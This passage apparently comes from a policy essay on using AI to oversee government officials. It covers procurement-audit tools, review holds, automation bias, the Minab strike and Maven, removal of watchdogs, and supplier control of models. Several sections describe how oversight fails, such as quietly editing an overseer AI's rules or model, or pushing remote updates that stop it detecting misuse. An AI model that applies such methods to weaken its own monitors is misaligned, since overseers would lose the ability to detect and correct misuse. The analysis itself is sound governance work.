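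One likely reason for the errors is that state-owned companies buy under a different law from ordinary agencies. Dantas and Martins recommend adapting the tests to that law. Other errors come from details that a text search can easily miss. *Matriz de evidências*, a record of alerts reviewed by Defence Ministry auditors, describes an alert about a registration that a 2025 tender required of companies. The auditors rejected it because the winner would have to show the registration only after the award, and no company had lost the chance to compete for lack of it.

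Dantas and Martins report that one auditor generally handles an alert within seven working days. The auditor may be doing other work during that time, but 15 minutes per flag looks optimistic. If each of the tax agency's 1,018 daily flags took one full day, the agency would need more than a thousand reviewers instead of 32.

Alice was still well worth using. Changes to three of the 17 tenders saved about R$18.4 million, which Dantas and Martins equate to roughly 60 years of an auditor's salary. A single tender for a data centre accounted for R$16.5 million of that. When one good alert can save that much, an office can afford to investigate many bad ones. A tax agency that catches an official opening a rival's return recovers no money, so its reviewers may find it harder to defend their budget.

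TCU's *Acompanhamento de aquisições de bens e serviços de TI*, a summary of the audit court's 2023–24 review of federal technology purchases, reports that the court analysed 196 tender notices and that agencies later revoked or suspended 61 of them. The court puts the financial benefit at about R$310 million. But its auditors also found tenders through procurement databases, the official gazette, news reports and their own experience, so these figures do not measure Alice's contribution.

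The CGU responded to false positives by reviewing its tests regularly and switching off the weakest. Borges and colleagues say that fewer false positives increased users' confidence and made audits more efficient. Switching off weak tests is sensible when the number of auditors is limited, but it is also the narrowing that Peterson's inequality predicts. A test that is usually wrong may still be the only one that detects some rare and serious fraud. To find out what it misses by switching off a test, the CGU would have to investigate a random sample of the tenders that no longer produce alerts.

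### Why abuse of power is harder to predict

The Brazilian results apply only partly to an AI that watches for abuse of power, and the base rate is one reason. Nearly half of the randomly audited municipalities were corrupt, which is odds of about 0.9 to 1. Among the 203 municipalities the program ranked highest, the odds were about 6 to 1, or nearly seven times as high. Misuse is much rarer in the tax agency example, so if a flag from the agency's overseer raised the odds of misuse by the same factor, only about one flagged action in 7,300 would be improper.

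Spending fraud also leaves past cases to learn from. The CGU's first 29 lotteries produced professional auditors' reports on 1,481 municipalities. *Gotham city. Predicting 'corrupted' municipalities with machine learning* (de Blasio, D'Ignazio and Letta, 2022), a study of Italy, had no such lottery to draw on and used police archives of corruption crimes to train its program instead. Public purchases also have prices that can be compared, so an inflated invoice can stand out even if nobody has seen that particular fraud before.

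Presidents and ministers who misuse the state leave far fewer examples, and the examples have little in common. Nixon's aides handed over a list of names, while Yoon sent helicopters to parliament. A program trained on one would be unlikely to detect the other. Many suspected abuses never reach a court, so there is often no agreed answer to train on. The cases that become public are also a biased sample, because they are the ones in which somebody refused, complained or made a mistake.

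Random audits could supply unbiased examples, but only slowly. If the tax agency had 94 reviewers examine 3,000 random actions every day, they would find about 22 improper ones a year. Most of those might involve employees looking up a neighbour or a former partner, which would teach the overseer very little about improper use by a minister.

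## When actions are finished before anyone can review them

An agency with too many actions to check can hire more reviewers, but they can't stop an action that is over before anyone sees it. Suppose a tax AI's only action one day is to email the opposition leader's tax return to a newspaper. An auditor reads the complete log that evening and recognises the abuse immediately, but the newspaper already has the return. The audit may still lead to a prosecution, which may deter the next official.

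### Which actions an agency can undo

How much protection an action needs beforehand depends largely on how much of it the agency can reverse.

| Action | What the agency can undo | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter | Everything, until someone sends it | Audit afterwards |
| Freezing a benefit | The missed payments, but not an eviction that follows | Delay, with notice to the recipient |
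| Disclosing a confidential file | Nothing | Automatic hold until a person approves |
| Arresting someone | The detention, but not the lost days or the damage to a reputation | Approval by two people |
| Launching a military strike | Nothing | Approval by two people, and limits on rate and scale |

A *delay* lets an action take effect after a set time unless someone stops it, while an *automatic hold* blocks the action unless someone approves it. The difference matters most when reviewers fall behind, because delayed actions go ahead unexamined while held ones wait. A delay works best when the affected person knows in time to object. Someone who gets two weeks' notice that her benefit will stop can send in a payslip, but a taxpayer usually doesn't know that an official is about to disclose his file.

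*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who approves each decision as "in the loop" and one who monitors and steps in on exceptions as "on the loop". Holding an action until someone approves it puts that person in the loop, while delaying it so that someone can stop it puts them on the loop. A person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance, but that review comes too late to stop a particular arrest.

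Requiring two people to approve an arrest protects against one who is careless or corrupt, provided that they don't both make the same mistakes. A second approver who sees the first one's signature may sign without checking, so the two should decide separately and answer to different superiors. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

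Limits on how fast and how widely an AI can act reduce harm even when nobody knows which actions are wrong. Suppose a fault makes a tax AI freeze the wrong bank accounts, and staff take two hours to notice. At 1,000 freezes a minute, it would freeze 120,000 accounts, but with a limit of 50 an hour, it would freeze 100. The limit also prevents the agency from acting faster than its reviewers can check. It would do little to stop an official from targeting twelve opponents, because twelve freezes would be well below the limit.

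### When a hold is worth the wait

A hold delays proper actions along with wrongful ones, so an agency has to compare the cost of the delay with the cost of the wrongful actions it would prevent. Suppose a tax AI is about to freeze a company's account because its records suggest fraud, and a reviewer could check the case within four hours. If the company is innocent, the freeze will cost it an average of $150,000 in missed wages and lost contracts. If it is guilty, there is a 1 per cent chance that its owner will move $200,000 abroad during the wait, an expected loss of $2,000. The reviewer's time costs $100. Reviewers stop 80 per cent of wrongful freezes and never refuse a proper one.

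If 50 of every 1,000 freezes are wrongful, reviewers will stop 40 of them and save innocent companies $6 million. Waiting costs the government $1.9 million on the 950 proper freezes, and the reviews cost $100,000. The hold is clearly worthwhile. In general, it is worthwhile when

p · d · L > (1 − p) · W + R

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrongful, *d* is the share of wrongful actions that reviewers stop, *L* is the loss from a wrongful action, *W* is the expected cost of delaying a proper one, and *R* is the cost of the review. With these figures, the two sides are equal when *p* is about 1.7 per cent. Below that, the agency does better to act immediately and audit later.

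The break-even point depends heavily on how well and how quickly reviewers work. If they stop only 20 per cent of wrongful freezes, *p* has to exceed about 6.6 per cent. If they stop 80 per cent but take a full day, and a guilty owner has a 20 per cent chance of moving the money in that time, *p* has to exceed 25 per cent. An agency that wants to use holds widely therefore needs reviewers on duty at night, or at least someone who can answer quickly.

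Nobody can convincingly quantify the harm of disclosing an opponent's tax return. Such disclosures are rarely urgent, so waiting does almost no harm and the agency can justify a hold without an exact figure. Weighing the harms is much harder when both acting and waiting could kill people.

### Emergencies and adversaries

An obvious objection to requiring review before an AI acts is that some situations are too urgent. A police AI that finds a kidnapped child's location at 3 a.m. should not hold it until someone can review it, and an air-defence system may have seconds to respond to a missile. A country that makes its systems wait for approval might also lose to one that doesn't.

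An agency can allow emergency exceptions to prior approval, much as the FBI's rules do for searches when lives are at risk, and make later review automatic. The action would go ahead as soon as an official declared an emergency, and the full record would go to an outside reviewer within, say, 24 hours. Any continuing measure, such as a frozen account or a phone tap, would end unless the reviewer confirmed it. The reviewer should also count each official's emergencies, because someone who declares them routinely is probably avoiding the wait for approval.

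Later review can end a phone tap but can't reverse a killing, so it can only deter irreversible acts. It deters least when the person declaring the emergency is the one abusing power. South Korea's president called his declaration of martial law a response to a crisis. An emergency exception that he could invoke alone would have let the military helicopters through. For actions against a parliament, a court or an election authority, someone outside the executive should also have to agree that there is an emergency.

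Many actions are urgent only because someone chose the timetable. A government must respond to an incoming missile before it lands, but a government planning to attack a building that has stood in the same place for years can check the building before choosing the date.

### Whether the reviewer really reviews

A hold does much less good if the reviewer approves whatever appears on the screen. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to *errors of commission*, in which someone follows the machine's bad advice, and *errors of omission*, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning.

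In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. They followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases and rejected it in the rest, whichever system it came from. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. A reviewer who stops many actions may likewise be stopping the wrong ones.

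Soldiers in training did better in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation was labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

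On the easier pictures, where people could check the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the comparison group in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. (The paper's main figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are lower because they also count cases in which the advice was correct.) The cadets were also more willing to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the comparison group.

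Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials, which would be serious in itself. But judging by the number of trials analysed, this figure seems to include cases in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to reject.

The cadets' low error rate may not carry over to real reviews. The cadets had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which earlier research has found to reduce over-reliance, whereas a reviewer normally sees the AI's conclusion first. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which matter a great deal when an oversight AI is supposed to raise the alarm, because a reviewer may take the absence of a flag as approval.

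Other experiments suggest changes an agency could make to its review desk. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. A screen that lets a reviewer approve a freeze with one click but requires a written explanation for a refusal would therefore encourage approvals. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy helped only partly. An unsure reviewer should be able to keep the hold in place and ask for more information without the agency counting it against her.

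### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He argued that the requirement then legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of a bad algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and the agency and its supplier can blame that person if something goes wrong. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises him as arguing that these policies are rubber stamps in practice.

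Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review and approve the plan. His argument applies directly to an oversight AI that passes flags to human reviewers, because a government could point to those reviewers to defend a system it should never have deployed.

Evidence from courts suggests that officials do not always defer to software. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss a court date. They conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on judges' bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. In Kentucky, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, judges at first adjusted to a tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their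 old habits. This doesn't show that judges oversee the tools well, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only limited evidence on when overriding them improves decisions. Judges are also unusually independent and can learn about a case in a hearing, while a reviewer clearing a queue has neither advantage.

Another reply is that better design can make review more than a formality, for instance by requiring reviewers to record their own decision before seeing the AI's. But *Cybernetic and Epistemic* notes that people like and trust such designs less than ones that let them over-rely on the AI, so an agency's own staff would press it to drop them.

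A person can also be useful without being good at spotting subtle errors. The South Korean airspace controller who delayed the helicopters needed only to notice that a question had gone unanswered and to have the authority to refuse. Human reviewers probably help most when an order would look wrong to an ordinary conscientious person, and least when a recommendation is plausible but based on bad data.

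Green is right that an agency should have to prove its reviewers' performance. The agency could plant wrongful requests in the reviewers' queue, as it would to test an oversight AI, and publish the share they stop. If they stop only one in five, the agency can't honestly describe human review as its main safeguard.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The 2026 war in Iran is the hardest recent test of whether people can review actions at speed. On 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli attack, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders choose and attack targets. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that preparing lists of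 proposed targets used to take staff hours, but that before this attack Maven cut much of the work to several minutes.

Maven also greatly reduces the number of people involved in targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using it with twenty people performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff. With fewer people handling each target, fewer have a chance to notice something wrong.

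One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people. The dead included at least 123 children according to the Los Angeles Times, or 120 according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), O'Connor's Newsweek analysis. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and by 2018 it had a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

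People who know about the strike disagree on how much AI contributed. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which conducted the attack, relied too much on Maven. Some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If they took the lack of a warning as reassurance, that was an error of omission. The officials also blamed the rushed timetable and the dismissal of most of the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one and did not review the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not required, and it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

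Former military officials quoted in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) say that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied Maven with stale data. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts are partly compatible, since human failures could have made the database wrong and staff could still have trusted Maven to catch an error it was not required to catch.

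The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor, so the public can't settle the dispute. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A draft defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. Most of what is known about the internal investigation comes from anonymous officials. United Nations investigators have publicly concluded that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

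None of the reporting shows that AI decided on the strike. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. But having formal authority is little evidence that they used it carefully. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told Newsweek that military operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude, the AI model inside Maven, drafts legal justifications for strikes. A lawyer with only a few minutes to review a fluent justification would struggle to discover that the building is a school. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues more generally that a person can remain responsible for a decision while the system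 shapes it by shifting their attention and confidence.

It might have helped if the software had automatically held every fixed target until an analyst confirmed from recent images that its military use had not changed. At ten minutes per check, 1,000 targets would have taken about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for each of twenty analysts. At an hour per check, the same analysts could have finished in five ten-hour days. The compound had been in the records for years, so the checks could have begun long before the attack, and the United States would still have kept the element of surprise. Mobile targets, such as missile launchers, would need a faster procedure.

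Palantir has since added something close to an oversight AI to Maven. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify the target, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. It has reportedly caught some anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries don't get such features because they rarely ask for them. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody assesses strikes afterwards, because the military then can't tell whether its tools are making them better or worse.

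Minab was apparently a mistake rather than an abuse of power. But a process that can approve a school because a database entry is out of date could also approve a target that someone had deliberately mislabelled.

### Law for actions at machine speed

Existing law mostly assumes that a person has time to intervene. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and it mentions automation bias. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this approach suits AI agents badly because they are meant to work largely without people. The Act also assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, whereas an agent can plan, adapt and use new tools. The paper adds that regulators who check only intermittently lack the means to oversee agents effectively and intervene when necessary. The EU has postponed the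 duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not have applied to a system like Maven even in Europe. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a nonbinding political declaration on military AI, which calls for training to reduce automation bias but not for giving reviewers more time.

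*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the legal check as fast as the action. A registry would link each AI system to a person or organisation legally responsible for it. Each system would also carry a "smart legal instrument", a legal document written partly as code, which software would evaluate before each action. The instrument could take account of the statutes and court decisions in force at the time. Someone could revoke the system's authority through what the paper calls a legal kill switch.

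For a tax AI, the instrument might allow it to freeze accounts of up to $50,000 in cases with an assigned investigator, and require a person's approval for anything larger. The software could check both conditions in milliseconds. Blycha and colleagues point out that ordinary security software can check whether an agent has permission to reach a database, but not whether anyone had the legal authority to grant it. They cite Robodebt as an example of automated decisions that did harm without adequate legal control. Under their scheme, a ruling against income averaging could in principle have stopped the next calculation, instead of leaving the department to decide whether to heed it.

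The scheme works best for conditions that software can apply mechanically, such as an amount, a date or a missing approval. Other clauses require interpretation, such as whether a freeze is "proportionate", and a language model evaluating them at high speed could make the same errors as any other AI judge. The instrument would not show an official's hidden motive. The paper lists empirical testing and a formal analysis of possible attacks among its open questions, so the case for the scheme rests on its design and not yet on results. Software can also apply only limits written in advance. The safest instruction for a request nobody anticipated is to hold it until a person can review it, which reintroduces the delay where the law is least clear.

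## Who controls the oversight AI

Holding an official's request for review protects nobody if that official can dismiss the reviewer. One of the tax official's superiors might also shut the oversight AI down, cut its budget, have a technician retrain it, or send its flags to a colleague who will ignore them. The oversight AI is independent only if these powers belong to people it doesn't monitor.

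### Four tests of independence

The most obvious test of who controls an oversight AI is who can dismiss the people who run it. If a minister can quickly close their office, the staff have a strong reason not to report on that minister.

Control of an overseer's budget also matters, because someone who can't fire the overseer may still be able to weaken it by withholding money. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written during the Biden administration, proposes the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) as a model for supervising national security AI. By the paper's figures, the board had $12.3 million and 25 staff in 2023, including one identified technologist. It was supposed to oversee counterterrorism programmes that had cost about $175 billion in 2018, or roughly $14,000 for every dollar of the board's budget. By comparison, the inspector general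 of the Department of Homeland Security had $214.9 million to oversee a single department.

The power to change the overseer's rules or AI model is the easiest to abuse unnoticed. Newspapers report a dismissal, but few people would hear that a technician had deleted "donors" from the overseer's list of protected groups. The overseer would still produce flags every day, but it would no longer flag cases involving donors.

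Finally, someone has to receive the flags. A police chief who administers his own force's number-plate searches may receive the alert about himself.

In the United States, the answers for five possible hosts would be roughly these:

| Host | Who can dismiss its head | Who pays | Who can change the rules or model | Who receives the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | The president | The agency | The agency | The agency's managers |
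| An inspector general | The president, after notice to Congress | Congress | The inspector general | The inspector general, who can tell Congress |
| The Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress | Congress | The GAO | Congress |
| A court like the surveillance court | Congress, by impeaching a judge | Congress | The court, with technical help | The judges |
| The company that supplies the AI | Its owners, though the agency can end the contract | The agency | The company | The company, if it may keep the data |

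The agency fails every test, but it has the best access to its own records and can hold a request within seconds. That makes it a reasonable host for an AI meant to catch junior staff who look up their neighbours, but a poor host for one meant to catch the agency's own leaders. Just Security warns that agency leaders often sideline internal civil liberties offices, and that determined agency lawyers may interpret away the safeguards on AI.

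An overseer that nobody could dismiss would be dangerous too, because its staff could read everything the government asks its AI to do. The aim is to give these powers to people outside the chain of command, preferably divided among several of them.

### The inspectors general

An inspector general seems like a natural choice to run the oversight AI, because the office already investigates misconduct inside a department and can report it to Congress. But on 24 January 2025, days into his second term, President Donald Trump fired 17 inspectors general. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* describes a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", after which the agencies cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings.

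The president may remove an inspector general, but the law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal. President Trump gave neither when he fired a group of inspectors general. GovExec's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that the White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" and that government lawyers argued that limits on removing them conflict with the president's constitutional powers. According to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*, the top Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked for the missing notice and reasons, and the president had not replied by September.

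Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could send Congress the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later, so losing those 30 days had not done them irreparable harm. The case resumed in July 2026 after a pause, and both sides were preparing to ask for judgment without a trial. The inspectors also want back pay. A notice requirement does little to protect an overseer if the worst consequence for a president who breaks it is back pay funded by the government.

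The president has also chosen some of the replacements. GovExec reports that the Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason, a former senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs, as the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs. Trump also replaced the acting inspector general at the Education Department, René Rocque, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into staff cuts. Nothing published proves that Trump replaced Rocque because of the complaint, but others in the same position may now hesitate to make one.

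If an oversight AI sent its flags only to an inspector general, the president could intercept them by firing that person. Sending each serious flag to two places at once, at least one of them outside the executive branch, would be safer because a dismissal could not then hide what the AI had already found.

### The privacy board

The privacy board has lost most of its members in a similar way. Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* reports that Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one Republican. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and a district court ruled in their favour that May. In July, the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, put the ruling on hold. According to Bloomberg Law, the appeals court said a law must explicitly restrict the president's removal power, and the board's statute doesn't.

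The appeal itself reached a panel of the same court in November 2026. The members argue that Congress showed it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a key clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). James (2026) warns in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the case could affect other agencies. The panel is also considering removals from a second board (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

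Without a quorum, the privacy board can't take on new projects, so the president could stop much of its work without abolishing it or cutting its budget. Its staff could still publish their study of FBI searches. An oversight AI should likewise keep running and sending flags when its governing board has too few members to meet.

### Trump v. Slaughter

A later case tested whether Congress could have protected such officials even with explicit wording. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By statute, the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired two of them in March 2025, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three on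 29 June 2026 that he was entitled to fire them.

The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss commissioners at the same agency. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them. It also argued that independent agencies are not free from politics, because commissioners whom the president can't remove tend to become more dependent on Congress. Voters then can't tell whom to blame when an agency does badly.

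Caputo partly agrees. He reads the ruling as an attempt to make government easier to understand by giving the public one person to hold responsible, but he thinks it weakens expert administration. Hidden misuse is a further problem, because voters can punish a president for opening opponents' tax returns only if they find out, and they may depend on an overseer to tell them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of other commissions at will. The dissenting justices argued that the Constitution has no provision on removing such officials and that the ruling upsets more than a century of practice. They also objected that the majority had left the Federal Reserve out of its ruling. In a separate case decided the same day, the Court upheld removal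 protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of its distinct history, which a new AI oversight commission would lack.

### What the ruling leaves for Congress and the courts

The majority opinion leaves Congress free to create independent agencies to help with its own work. It distinguishes the power to bring lawsuits, which belongs to the executive, from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist the legislature. The GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, could therefore probably run an oversight AI that reads logs, flags requests and reports what it finds.

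An oversight AI controlled by Congress probably could not order the tax agency to stop a search. In *Bowsher v. Synar*, a 1986 case about the head of the GAO, Congress's audit agency, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't give executive powers to an official it can remove. Deciding how the law applies to a particular request, and enforcing that decision, looks very much like executive power. Yet a human reviewer needs the authority to stop or reverse an action. American law makes it difficult to give any body other than a court both that authority and independence from the president.

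Congress could have the GAO run the oversight AI and report patterns to Congress, and have judges decide whether the most sensitive requests could go ahead. A statute might, for example, forbid a tax AI to open a legislator's return without a judge's approval. *Slaughter* doesn't threaten ordinary federal judges, who serve for life. It leaves open whether Congress may protect the judges of more specialised courts, including the Tax Court, from removal, so a new tribunal of such judges would be riskier.

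Judges could handle only a small number of requests, and they would need better information than the surveillance court usually gets. That court learned about the FBI's participants filter because Justice Department lawyers told it. An oversight AI that could send serious flags directly to the judges would give them a source that government lawyers didn't control. The GAO would need access to logs that the executive holds and may refuse to hand over.

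Congress could also ignore the flags it receives. If the president's party controls the relevant committee, its chair may have little interest in pursuing a flag about the president. Sending every serious flag to the senior members of both parties would make it harder to suppress, but would also increase the risk that someone leaks it for political advantage.

Congress has other ways to protect an overseer that stays in the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and that Congress could require supermajority votes on commissions with members from both parties. Such a commission might need four out of five votes to change the overseer's model, so at least one member of the minority party would have to agree. The president could still fire that member, but the change would still need a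 minority-party vote. However, a minority could also block a necessary repair.

Quorum rules need more care. A quorum rule can restrain an agency that regulates the public, because it can't act with too few members. But if a watchdog has the same rule, a president can halt new investigations by firing its members.

The staff who review flags may have more protection from dismissal than the officials who lead them. *Slaughter* did not settle whether the president can freely dismiss lower-ranking officials. In October 2026, federal judge Jesse Furman ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor and the daughter of former FBI director James Comey. According to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*, Furman found that the department had violated the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. ABC News' *Judge rules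 Trump DOJ ‘unlawfully’ fired Maurene Comey* reports that he rejected the government's reliance on *Slaughter* and that the department plans to appeal. If Furman's reasoning is upheld, Congress can still give career reviewers some job security. Meanwhile, the administration is moving some career posts into a category that lacks job security.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that supplies a government AI is outside the executive branch and can refuse to sell. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what may happen when a supplier tries to use that power. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label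 for suppliers it considers a security threat.

Courts have ruled differently on two designations that the government made under different laws. O'Keefe notes that Judge Rita Lin, in California, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

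There is a good argument for letting a supplier set limits, because it knows its model's weaknesses and can refuse before any harm occurs, while a court usually hears a case afterwards. Congress has also left many questions open, including whether the military may use language models in lethal autonomous weapons and who decides what counts as a "lawful use". Until it answers them, a contract may be the only written limit.

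But nobody elected the supplier, and the limits it sets may reflect its commercial interests or its executives' opinions. A democratic government could reasonably object to a company deciding which lawful operations its armed forces may carry out. The security argument also has force, because a commander who relies on a model needs to know that the supplier can't change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, whether on principle, by mistake or because someone has infiltrated the company.

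A supplier that can update an oversight AI remotely can also stop it from detecting improper use. A government could reduce this danger by having the organization that hosts the AI keep its own copy of the model and install updates only after testing them. The host would then need engineers who could run the model.

Much improper use would also fall outside contract limits. Anthropic's two restrictions covered broad categories, and neither would obviously have stopped an official from examining the tax returns of twelve opponents. To catch that, the company would have to review individual requests, which it can't do later if its contract bars it from keeping data. The supply-chain designation also gives other suppliers a reason to stay quiet, since they could lose more than one contract by objecting.

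### Approval by Congress before deployment

O'Keefe wants elected representatives to set these limits. Under his proposal, Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, and bar the executive from using AI in them without specific approval. Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who wilfully helped them.

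To get approval, the president would submit a detailed plan covering the AI system, its safeguards, its permitted uses and users, its oversight, and the changes the agency could make later. Congress would negotiate over the plan and vote on an ordinary bill. The bill could limit how long the approval lasts, require reports that other AI systems might produce automatically, and make the approval void if the agency broke any condition. Testing would not need approval, and neither would narrow systems that are unlikely to replace many officials.

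Congress would need experts to assess such plans, so O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office. It would have separate staff for the majority and minority parties, some shared nonpartisan staff, and secure computers for classified systems. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would have significant protection. An office like this could also receive flags from an oversight AI after deployment, and the minority's experts could read them even if the majority wanted to ignore them.

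O'Keefe regards Congress's dysfunction as perhaps the most compelling argument against his plan. A polarised Congress might block useful systems or fail to vote on them. He replies that automating the executive branch without much stronger oversight from Congress would be disastrous. He also points out that early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations. That precedent shows that Congress can make detailed decisions, but not that it can revise them every few months as AI models change.

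Approving systems through ordinary legislation is legally sensible because it avoids the "legislative veto", which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. That veto had let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law for the president to sign. But approval by statute makes mistakes hard to undo. If Congress discovered that an approved system was helping the president persecute opponents, the president could veto a bill to withdraw approval. Short expiry dates would therefore be essential, because the president would then have to persuade Congress to renew the approval.

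Approval would also leave gaps. O'Keefe would exempt much of the government's ordinary work, so a tax AI that selected civil audits might not need approval. Even for a protected use, Congress would examine only the system and its rules. His plan relies on reporting and continued oversight to catch an official who later misuses the system.

### Caputo's dossier and judicial deference

Caputo proposes that agencies document and test their AI systems so that courts can check them. An agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system it used in official decisions, recording the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A person who challenged a decision could then find out which version had helped make it and how well that version had performed in tests.

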